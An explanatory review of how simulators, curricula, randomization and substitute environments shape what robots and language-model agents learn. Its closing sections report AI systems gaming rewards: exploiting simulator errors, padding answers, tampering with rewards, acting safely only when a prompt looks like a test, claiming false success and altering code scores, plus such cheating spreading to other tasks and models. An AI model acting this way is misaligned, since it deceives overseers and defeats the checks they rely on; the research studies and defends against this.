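Stronger help can also change which skills a robot learns. *WARL* (Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) lets a policy apply forces and torques directly to a four-legged robot's body. Robots that moved their joints at random for 10 seconds stayed within about a metre of their starting point. With random forces of up to 500 newtons added, some travelled more than 10 metres. Training alternates between two phases until almost no force remains. In the first, the policy learns while choosing the forces itself. In the second, it learns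 to reproduce the movement with the joints, helped by weakened copies of forces that worked.

The method learned a range of jumps without separately tuned rewards, but Yoneda and colleagues found that it could produce behaviour that used the robot's body and footholds poorly. In one of their courses, the robot had to cross a 1.4-metre gap containing two footholds, each 20 cm square. A robot that can fly across the gap does not need to practise stepping on them. Once the force is removed, the robot can no longer fly, but it may still attempt a route better suited to flying than to legged movement.

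### What happens if the help never ends

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, tested both temporary and permanent help. They tilted gravity by 5° in the simulator while keeping the floor flat, so a G1 robot walked as if downhill. In one version, the tilt stayed at full strength for 150 curriculum episodes, shrank steadily to zero over the next 50, and stayed there for the rest of training.

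They measured efficiency by the cost of transport, which is the mechanical work of the joints divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled. An ordinary robot's cost of transport at 1 metre per second was about 0.45. The tilt supplied about a fifth of that energy, or $\sin 5^\circ \approx 0.09$ on the same scale. The table shows the cost of transport on level ground for three types of training with the same rewards.

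| Training | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Never tilted | 0.449 | 0.558 |
| Tilted, then level | 0.439 | 0.534 |
| Always tilted | 0.455 | 1.085 |

The top two rows are averages over five training runs, and the last row is an average over three. In the same three runs, the robots that never had a tilt scored 0.442 and 0.542.

This experiment nearly runs both persistence tests from the start of the report. Robots trained only with the tilt used twice as much energy as the control at 2 metres per second, and their speed error was 161% larger. After practice under normal gravity, robots no longer depended on the tilt and were slightly more efficient than the control. Because the figures measure energy and not a particular habit, they don't show whether the always-tilted robots still moved as if they were going downhill.

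Starting with too much tilt made the robots less efficient even after they had finished training under normal gravity. In a series of runs with an added penalty on the joints' positive work, robots that trained without a tilt used 153 joules per metre. Those that started with a 5° tilt used 146, but those that started with 8° used 200. One of the three 8° runs failed to converge.

When Choi and colleagues extended the method to all walking directions, robots commanded to walk slowly backwards learned to hop on both feet during the assisted stage. The researchers added a penalty, only during the curriculum, for having both feet off the ground, and none of the final policies hopped. The result doesn't show whether practice under normal gravity would have stopped the hopping without the penalty.

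On the real robot, the full method reduced the energy used to walk forward by 16.3% when combined with a reward for human-like movement. Without that reward, the reduction was 4.5%, which was within the variation between trials. Each condition used one policy and two to six walks per direction. The full method also added several rewards and widened the range of commands over time, so the reduction can't be attributed to the tilt alone.

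### Keeping the order of stages but not the policy

A policy trained in a simple environment can learn behaviors that work poorly in a more realistic one. To avoid this, a designer can transfer only the sequence of tasks. In *ACuTE*, Shukla, Thierauf and colleagues (2022) used a grid world to find a good sequence, then trained a new policy on matching tasks in a more realistic simulator.

In the target task, a wheeled robot called a TurtleBot moved around a 4-by-4-metre area, "broke" two trees and a rock to collect materials, and made a stone axe at a crafting table. The corresponding grid had 10 by 10 squares. The search for a curriculum built up a sequence of four tasks:

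1. Generate candidate first tasks at random, varying the size of the area, the number of objects, the starting inventory and the goal.
2. Train an agent on each candidate and keep the four that agents learned in the fewest episodes.
3. Generate 20 possible next tasks for each of these, train on them, and again keep the best four.
4. Repeat until the sequence ends in the target task.

The formula $P^{\text{HF}} = aP^{\text{LF}} + b$ converted each setting in the low-fidelity grid ($P^{\text{LF}}$) to the corresponding setting in the high-fidelity simulator ($P^{\text{HF}}$). The robot learned the converted tasks in order, carrying its policy from each to the next.

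This robot reached the target performance about 54 million steps sooner than one that learned from scratch, and 35 million steps sooner than one that used a method for transferring knowledge from the grid world itself. These figures count the steps spent on earlier stages in the realistic simulator. The researchers then added fires that ended the episode on contact. Learning from scratch did not succeed within 100 million steps, but the curriculum still worked. It also worked when they added random errors to the conversion formula, although the version with fires took longer. They also ran the policy on a real TurtleBot, which completed the task in a demonstration without further training.

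The robot couldn't pick up habits from the grid through its network weights, but the converted stages could still teach shortcuts of their own. Some of these stages had different goals from the target task and gave an extra reward for breaking useful objects, so they were environment swaps under the definitions used here. If the delivery robot's designers used the maze this way, they might learn that short corridors should come before long ones, but they would still have to vary the door's position in the simulated building. Shukla and colleagues measured learning speed and didn't test whether the converted stages taught such shortcuts.

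### Randomizing what the designer doesn't know

Restoring a suspended rule requires knowing the rule. Designers often don't know the exact friction of a floor or the delay in a motor, so most simulators contain small errors that nobody put there deliberately. Domain randomization handles this uncertainty in three steps:

1. List the simulator settings that might be wrong, and choose a range for each.
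2. Draw new values from these ranges, usually at the start of each episode.
3. Train the policy to do well on average over all the draws.

If $\xi$ stands for one complete set of values and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution they come from, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \xi\right]\right].$$

For the humanoid that learned to stand up, Huang and colleagues varied the trunk's mass from 2 kg below normal to 5 kg above and shifted its centre of mass horizontally by up to 12 cm. They also varied friction from 0.1 to 1 and delayed commands by up to 100 milliseconds, among other changes.

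Randomizing a cue has much the same effect as balancing it did for the image classifiers. If the simulator chooses each door's colour at random in every episode, the delivery robot finds the exit no more often by heading for green doors than by picking a door at random. Training then reinforces whichever cues still identify the exit.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They trained a network to locate simple objects on a table using only simulated pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, and a robot using such a network grasped the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell when the training pictures contained fewer than about 1,000 different textures, so a few variations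 of a cue may not be enough.

Physical settings are harder because the right action often depends on them. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 settings, including the masses of the arm's parts and the friction of the puck. The table shows success rates on the real arm.

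| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, network with memory | 89% | 28 |

Randomization clearly helped, although there were few trials. Memory also appeared to help, possibly because a policy with memory can use the puck's earlier responses to adjust its actions.

### Why memory helps

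The robot in the earlier example earns 10 for cutting a corner on carpet, −6 for cutting one on polished tile, and 4 for a wide turn on either. Here, it can't see the floor, and half the simulated buildings are carpeted throughout while the other half are tiled throughout. As before, a robot without memory does best by always turning wide, which earns 4 per corner, while one that knew the floor in advance would average 7.

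With memory, the robot can cut the first corner to find out. If it doesn't slip, it goes on cutting, and if it does, it turns wide from then on. Over $n$ corners its average total is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(-6 + 4(n-1)\bigr) = 7n - 5.$$

The robot with memory loses 5 in total compared with the robot that knew the floor, however long the run. The robot without memory loses 3 at every corner, or 300 over 100 corners.

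Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove a general version of this result. They compare the policy that does best on average across the randomized simulators with the best policy for the real world. Over $H$ steps, the total loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$ at most, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If the simulators are easy to tell apart, the total loss barely grows, as in the corner example. Both results require a policy that can use its history.

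Unlike the guarantees of Cutler and colleagues, the theory requires no practice in the real world, but it makes strong assumptions. One of the simulators must match reality, training must find the policy with the best average performance, and the robot must be able to recover from any mistake. The last assumption fails if, for example, cutting a corner on tile could send the robot down a flight of stairs, because it might then be unable to use what it had learned.

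### Ranges that widen as the robot improves

Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult because narrow ranges may not include the real values, and wide ones can make the task too hard to learn at first. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) automated the choice. The range for each setting started at a single value. In some episodes, the method fixed one setting at the edge of its current range and recorded how well the policy did there. The edge moved outwards if the policy did well over many such episodes and moved back if it did poorly.

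In this curriculum, the stages become more varied while the level of detail stays the same. In OpenAI's simulated tests, the policy learned faster when the randomization ranges started narrow and widened gradually than when they were wide from the start.

The team tested each policy on the real hand with ten trials of a maximally difficult scramble. A full solution took 43 successful steps, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged about 2 steps, and one with automatic ranges about 4. A policy trained much longer with automatic ranges averaged about 27, got halfway in 60% of its trials, and solved the cube in 20%. Most of the improvement came only with this extra training, which the policy with hand-chosen ranges didn't receive.

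### An agent that exploited its learned simulator

Randomness can also protect against errors that a designer can't list. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network that simulated the target environment, a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The agent scored one point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

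Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller using only these predictions.

In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the imaginary monsters from shooting, or made a fireball vanish as it formed. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game. The predictor had learned only from random play, so it made errors in situations that random players seldom reached, and a controller could raise its score by exploiting those errors. The controller also received the predictor's internal state as an input, which made the errors easier to find.

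The researchers made this harder by raising the predictor's temperature, which controls how randomly it selects the next event. The table gives average scores. Random play scored 210 in the real game.

| Temperature during training | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

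The agents with the best simulated scores did no better than random players in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, this happened even without an exploit. The simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it couldn't learn to dodge. The simulator had lost the main danger of the task, much as the painted Sokoban stage lost the colour that mattered.

The rise from 868 to 1,092 is better evidence that extra randomness makes exploitation harder, since the simulator already produced fireballs at a temperature of 1.00. An exploit that depends on an exact sequence of events often fails when those events are uncertain. The increase is larger than chance would usually produce over 100 games, although separately trained controllers might vary more. At 1.15, the simulated fireballs moved less predictably than real ones, so a less faithful simulator produced the better player.

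Raising the temperature makes every step of one simulator noisier, so it isn't quite domain randomization, which draws a new set of conditions for each episode. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber also proposed a more direct remedy, in which the trained agent plays the real game and the simulator is retrained with the results added to its data. This would correct the errors the agent had been exploiting, much as Cutler and colleagues' learner could return to a simpler model and correct its values. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, draws the general lesson that an agent trained in a world model optimizes against the quirks of a neural network.

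### What randomization can't cover

Domain randomization varies only what the simulator contains. If a simulator's walls let robots slide along them at every level of friction, randomizing the friction won't teach a robot that walls can stop it. The designer has to notice the missing rule and add it. Randomizing the floor's friction also leaves the layout unchanged, so a door at the end of the corridor stays there.

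A policy with memory can sometimes cope with changes that were not in its training. OpenAI's robot hand could still manipulate the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which they had simulated. The effects of such changes on the hand may resemble some mixture of the randomized settings. If training leaves out a whole kind of event, the policy has no such resemblance to rely on.

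Wide ranges can also make a robot too cautious. A robot that can't tell carpet from tile turns wide at every corner, even in a building with no tile. In the Doom experiment, raising the temperature from 1.15 to 1.30 led to a less risky strategy, with steadier scores but a lower average. Such caution succeeds on average in training but wastes time in the target, and a robot that is always cautious may never gather the evidence that its caution is unnecessary.

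Current humanoid projects still rely on randomization, often together with temporary help. Choi and colleagues randomized friction and body mass and pushed their simulated robots every five seconds. They did so in every condition, so randomization can't explain the differences between the tilted and untilted robots. It also wasn't enough to let the always-tilted robots walk efficiently on level ground, because it never removed the tilt.

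Huang and colleagues found that randomization substantially reduced the gap between simulation and reality for their standing robot, and that randomizing the position of the centre of mass mattered most. The real G1 stood up, but its knee and hip joints still moved at noticeably different speeds from the simulated ones, which suggests that the simulator's motor model was wrong in a way the random ranges didn't capture. The method also worked on two larger humanoids, but they needed stiffer joints than in simulation to make up for weak torque, and they held their upper bodies differently. The researchers couldn't tell whether the training method or the hardware was responsible.

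## Language-model agents trained with simulated tools, users and games

Language-model agents write messages and call tools, for example to search the web or change a flight booking, so their practice environments have to imitate software and people rather than physics, as a robot simulator does. Developers often use a second language model to simulate the tools and the customers. They also train agents on games whose rules and goals differ from those of the final task. Agents have gained useful skills from both kinds of practice, but most tests measure overall success, and few would reveal a particular bad habit.

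### Why agents practise on imitations

Reinforcement learning can take millions of tool calls. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GTM* that web search services typically take two to three seconds per query and may accept only 100 queries a minute. At that limit, a million searches take about a week. Many services also charge for each call, and their interfaces change, so engineers have to keep repairing the connection.

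Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that mistakes in real systems can also be expensive and hard to undo. An agent practising on an airline's real booking system would sometimes cancel the wrong flight. Common training methods compare many attempts at each task, so someone would have to restore every record before each attempt, whereas a simulated booking system can be reset automatically.

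### Four places where practice and use differ

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* sorts the differences between simulation and reality by the parts of a Markov decision process. The table gives its main examples for language-model agents.

| Part | Typical practice | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clean requests, mostly in English | Typing errors, other languages, faulty speech transcripts |
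| Action | A few clearly different tools | Many overlapping tools, some with misleading names |
| Transition | Every call works at once | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete replies |
| Reward | Points for the right result | Time and money matter too |

Its most detailed example concerns observation. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's tool-calling error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English. All five models in the comparison made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they were probably trained on far less Igbo, so weak language skills can't be the whole explanation.

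An agent could have learned the shortcut of copying the user's words into the tool call, which works whenever the user and the software share a language. Error rates alone don't show what the models learned in training. As a research agenda, the paper recommends a version of domain randomization in which developers reword requests, add decoy tools and make some calls fail. It doesn't train agents to test this.

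### A search engine that gets worse on purpose

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) taught language models to look up answers without giving them a search engine. A second language model answered each query with five short documents. They had first fine-tuned this simulator on queries and documents from a real search engine, with the documents sorted by whether they contained enough information to answer the query. Changing a word or two in the simulator's instructions then made it write either useful or noisy documents.

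The curriculum raised the share of noisy documents over time. The probability of noise rose from $p_{\text{start}}$ to $p_{\text{end}}$. With the default setting, after a fraction $t$ of the training steps it was

$$p(t) = p_{\text{start}} + (p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}})\,\frac{4^{t}-1}{3}.$$

If the probability rises from 0 to 50%, it is about 17% halfway through training and 30% after three quarters, so much of the deterioration comes late. Other curricula for agents adjust to the learner. For example, RLVE, described by Li, Jin and colleagues, moves on to harder problems once the agent's success rate on the current hardest ones passes a threshold.

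Replacing the search engine with a simulator only lowers fidelity, because the agent's goal and actions stay the same and only the documents are imitations. But the simulator's instructions include the question and its correct answer, so that it can write about facts it didn't learn in training. It could therefore produce a helpful document even for a bad query, when a real search engine would return little of use. An agent trained this way might learn that the choice of query doesn't matter.

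If agents did learn this, it didn't hurt their performance much. Every agent used Google in the tests, and Sun and colleagues report that theirs did better than Search-R1, which had trained with a real search engine. A simulator with 7 billion parameters produced agents about as good as those trained on real search, and one with 14 billion produced better ones. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the worsening documents contributed. It is also a zero-shot test, because the agents had not trained with Google.

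### Moving from a simulated tool to the real one

Ren and colleagues did continue training on a real tool. Their simulator, GTM, is a small language model that can imitate any tool from its description. They trained it on examples covering more than 20,000 tools, then used it to train agents in three settings. The first two rows of the table give scores out of 1. The last row gives the share of test problems on which the agent's code for graphics processors ran at least as fast as the standard version.

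| Tool | Simulator only | Real tool only | Simulator, then real tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.418 | 0.424 | Not tested |
| Document retrieval | 0.34, then collapsed | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Code checker | 5% | 8% | Not tested |

For web search, agents trained with the simulator did almost as well as agents trained with the real service, and a training step took 105 seconds instead of 661. Document retrieval was harder because the researchers had removed all similar tools from the simulator's training data. An agent trained only with the simulator improved for about 40 steps and then got much worse. Another agent, trained for 30 steps with the simulator and 70 with the real tool, did as well as one trained for all 100 with the real tool.

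Because the number of steps was equal, this is a fairly good test of whether the simulated stage did lasting harm, and the final accuracy showed no sign of any. The test didn't measure particular habits, such as careless queries, so one could have survived without lowering the score. Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse of the simulator-only agent to accumulating errors. The agent might also have begun to exploit the simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did in Doom. GTM, like the simulator in ZeroSearch, received the correct answers during training, which gave the agent something to exploit.

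### Practice workplaces written by a language model

For each of about 15,000 tasks in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large language model invented a situation, such as an engineer repairing a database, and about four tools that existed only as descriptions. A smaller model played both the tools and the user. It kept a list of earlier tool calls and replies for each task, so the same call got the same answer on every attempt.

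The agent's instructions left out important details, which the simulated user revealed only when asked. A language model also graded each attempt. The grade was the average of the share of subgoals completed and the share of necessary questions asked, or zero if the agent did anything the task prohibited. An agent that completed three of four subgoals and asked half the necessary questions would score $(0.75+0.5)/2 = 0.625$.

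The researchers tested the agents, without further training, on seven sets of tasks with tools they had not seen. An agent with 8 billion parameters averaged 42.9%, compared with 31.7% for a model of the same size trained on 30,000 existing mathematics and search problems and 36.0% for Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger. Because the existing problems involve few tools and no customers, the comparison between the two smaller models mainly shows that relevant practice helps, and doesn't establish that training with simulated tools works better than training with real ones.

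The researchers also removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. The table shows success rates on three kinds of customer service tasks and the average for a separate set of multi-step tool tasks.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Airline | Telecom | Retail | Other tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.5% | 28.1% |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 22.0% | 26.1% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
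| Plus invented workplaces, all details given | 22.0% | 28.9% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| Plus invented workplaces, details missing | 34.5% | 38.2% | 57.2% | 42.6% |

Training in the invented workplaces gave almost no benefit when the instructions contained all the information the agents needed. Those agents never had to ask a customer a question, which is essential in customer service. The simplification had removed an essential part of the task, much as the painted Sokoban stage removed the colour of the box. Making the tool simulator about eight times larger didn't improve the agents. ZeroSearch did benefit from larger simulators, perhaps because imitating a search engine takes factual knowledge, while an invented tool only has to give plausible and consistent replies.

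Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, compared simulated and real practice more directly. They had GPT-5 and o4-mini write complete records of imaginary agents at work, including the tools' outputs, and fine-tuned smaller models to imitate them. Models trained on simulated records did about as well as those trained on the same number of records from real software, and better on one benchmark. With more simulated records, their advantage grew. The strength of the models that wrote the records may explain some of this advantage.

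In a second experiment, the researchers took a model already fine-tuned on simulated office work and gave it 64 steps of reinforcement learning, either in a simulation or in the benchmark's own office software. The training tasks used one application, and the test tasks used two or three.

| Further training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Real office software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
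| Simulated office software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The percentages for two applications match 31 and 33 successes in 51 tasks, so the difference between real and simulated practice could be chance. Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that training in the simulator worked better because it explained mistakes. When an agent scheduled a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a fixed error message, while the simulator pointed out the clash with a lunch break. These explanations resemble the upward pull that helped a humanoid robot stand, because the agent must later work without them.

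In the middle row, training in the real environment follows a simulated stage, as in Ren and colleagues' work on document retrieval. The experiment had no comparison model that practised in the real software without the simulated stage, so it can't show whether simulated records had left habits that real practice failed to remove.

Both studies of practice workplaces also used $\tau^2$-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the databases and tools are working software but a language model plays the customer. An agent that learns in training to rely on unusually helpful customers may still score well on this test, because the simulated customers there may be unusually helpful too.

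### Customers who are too helpful

Real customers behave differently from simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of that benchmark. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

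The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at the start, while people might begin by saying only that they needed help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people complained, whereas simulated customers often just tried something else. The researchers combined measures of behaviour, task success and customer ratings into an index out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Instructing one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some features more realistic but lowered its overall score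 from 70.9 to 64.6.

Zhou and colleagues tested a finished agent without training one, so their results show that the environment is unrealistic but not that an agent learns a shortcut from it. An agent trained with their simulated customers could learn to act on the first message without checking for missing information. Lyu and colleagues discourage this by training with a simulated user who withholds details at first, but that user knows the answer and gives it when asked. A real customer may not know the answer, or may lose patience after three questions.

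The participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, and people with their own money at stake may behave differently. A less realistic customer is sometimes harder for the agent. The agent succeeded less often with four models built specifically to imitate people than with real participants, probably because those models followed their instructions poorly.

Li, Jin and colleagues warn that simulated web pages written by language models may change in impossible ways, give the wrong feedback or follow inconsistent rules, and that agents can learn habits that work only with these errors. Many practice environments also draw tasks from fixed templates, so an agent may learn the template. For instance, if the cheapest flight is always the right answer in the practice tasks, an agent can learn to ignore a customer's request to arrive before noon.

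A survey distinguishes correctness from fidelity. A simulated booking site may run without a fault and still lack the delays, changing pages and confused customers of a real one. Developers can test correctness with established methods, such as running the program and checking that each task has a solution, but tests of fidelity and variety are at an early stage. The survey gives these as general warnings and does not estimate how often agents learn such habits.

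### Games that improve mathematics

Some training environments are not designed to resemble the target. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker), then tested them on eight sets of exam-style questions, mostly in mathematics and science. This is a complete environment swap because the games' rules, actions and goals all differ from those of a mathematics exam.

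The model played both sides. As it improved, so did its opponent, which produced a curriculum without anyone having to design one. Each game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, but some positions are easier to win from than others, so the researchers subtracted the average result for that game and role:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

Here $R_p$ is the result for player $p$ and $b_{G,p}$ is that player's running average in game $G$. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this adjustment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 steps and lost its ability to generalise.

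The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

| Game training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 expert games | 39.7% |
| Playing itself, Kuhn poker only | 43.4% |
| Playing itself, all three games | 44.5% |

Playing against a fixed opponent worked much worse, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's strategy. The opponent's weaknesses acted like a flaw in a simulator, and self-play kept changing them. Liu and colleagues also found examples of the same kinds of reasoning in the games and the mathematics, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. They looked for these examples after training, so the examples illustrate an explanation more than they test it.

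Part of the gain may come from drawing out abilities the models already had. Three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2. A few hundred training steps on almost any task that rewards careful reasoning might help a base model reason at length. But this can't be the whole explanation if, as Liu and colleagues report, a model already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also benefited.

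*Play to Generalize* (2025) compares training on games with training on mathematics. Its model learned from Snake and a game about rotating objects. It scored 0.5% higher on mathematics than MM-Eureka-Qwen-7B, a model trained on mathematical data, and 28.7% higher on geometry. The near-tie on mathematics is more informative, because a gap as large as the one in geometry may be due as much to a weakness in the other model as to the games. The rotation game helped more with geometry, while Snake helped more with another set of visual questions.

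These results are strong evidence that an environment swap can teach useful skills, but the tests are unlikely to reveal harmful habits learned from the games. Examination questions involve no opponent, so a model that had learned to bluff in poker, or to treat every negotiation as a contest with one winner, could still solve an equation. Testing for such a habit would require a task in which it could appear, such as helping two colleagues agree on a schedule, and a comparison with the same model before it trained on the games.

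### Flawed rewards and unrealistic environments

The reward in tic-tac-toe always correctly identifies the winner, even though the game is nothing like a mathematics exam. In the customer-service study, the customers are real people, but the reward often differs from their judgment of whether the agent succeeded. It depends only on whether the airline's or shop's database ends in the expected state. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that earned the full reward. Making the customers more realistic would not correct such a reward.

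Sun and colleagues met a similar problem in their search experiment. Their first reward checked for the correct answer, and models learned to write very long answers that were more likely to contain it. The researchers switched to a reward based on the number of words that match:

$$r = \frac{2 \times \text{matching words}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the correct answer}}.$$

If the correct answer has two words, giving exactly those words scores 1, while a 20-word answer that contains them scores $4/22 \approx 0.18$. The long answers exploited the scoring, so they would probably have appeared with a real search engine too.

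Developers often use another language model to judge answers, and some judges accept empty or meaningless ones. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that a list of a judge's flaws doesn't predict which ones a model will learn to exploit in training. It describes an earlier experiment in which one judge failed many tests but was never exploited during training, while a more accurate judge built from the same model was. A model can only learn an exploit that it sometimes produces by chance.

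The difficulty of the task matters as well. A common training method compares several attempts at the same problem and gives attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 on a problem where all 15 other attempts fail. Its weight is then about 3.9. If seven honest attempts also succeed, the weight is only 1. An exploit therefore has the most influence on problems the model can't yet solve, which is a reason to start with easier ones. An easy first stage wouldn't remove the exploit, though, and the model could still discover it when the problems got harder.

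Reinforcement learning itself seems to make agents more likely to exploit loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks that require tools, and finds that reinforcement learning is associated with substantially more exploitation on the same tasks. It also cites work suggesting that models that learn to exploit loopholes may behave deceptively in other situations.

### Exploits that spread to other tasks and models

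Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, led language models through a series of increasingly serious exploitable tasks, and found that a small share of attempts went on to tamper with the reward itself, which retraining on the early tasks reduced but did not eliminate. A study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 examined a wider set of flaws. Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues at IBM and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab built four training tasks, each with a deliberate weakness. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes them:

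| Task | Weakness | What models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to harmful and harmless requests | The two kinds came in different writing styles | To behave safely when the style suggested a test |
| Answer questions and grade the answers | Few audits | To claim success whether or not the answer was right |
| Summarise a text | The score counted overlapping words | To raise the score with less useful summaries |
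| Write code | The model could interfere with the scoring | To change the score instead of solving the task |

Exploits appeared in almost every case, whether the model was a base model or had been trained to follow instructions or reason step by step. In the first two tasks, models found the exploit by chance and repeated it after it earned a reward. In the summary task, the exploit earned a reward from the beginning. Exploits became more frequent as models became more capable, and often appeared alongside real improvement, so they could go unnoticed as scores rose.

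IBM Research argues that this problem is broader than a badly designed reward. The first task supports that view best, because models relied on writing style much as the image classifier relied on brightness. The self-grading and summary tasks are harder to distinguish from cases of flawed reward, since both rewarded something other than good work. In the coding task, the problem was what the model was able to do. A realistic environment could contain any of these weaknesses. Real companies, for example, audit only some of their work, and real users write differently from testers.

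The researchers then found that models that had learned one exploit were generally more likely to use another, or discovered it sooner. When they fine-tuned a second model on the outputs of one that had learned to cheat, the second model also cheated more. IBM Research's article gives the direction of these effects but not their size. If they are large, a flaw in one practice environment could affect how models behave on tasks without that flaw, and could also affect later models that never trained in that environment.

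Cheating that spreads to a new task may not survive further training on a corrected one. To test whether it does, researchers would have to train the cheating model on a corrected version of the task, then make the exploit available again. The classifier experiments suggest that the form of the correction would matter. If it only makes cheating impossible, the habit may survive, as reliance on the box did after training on pictures without the box. Training would be more likely to remove the habit if cheating remained possible but lost the model its reward.
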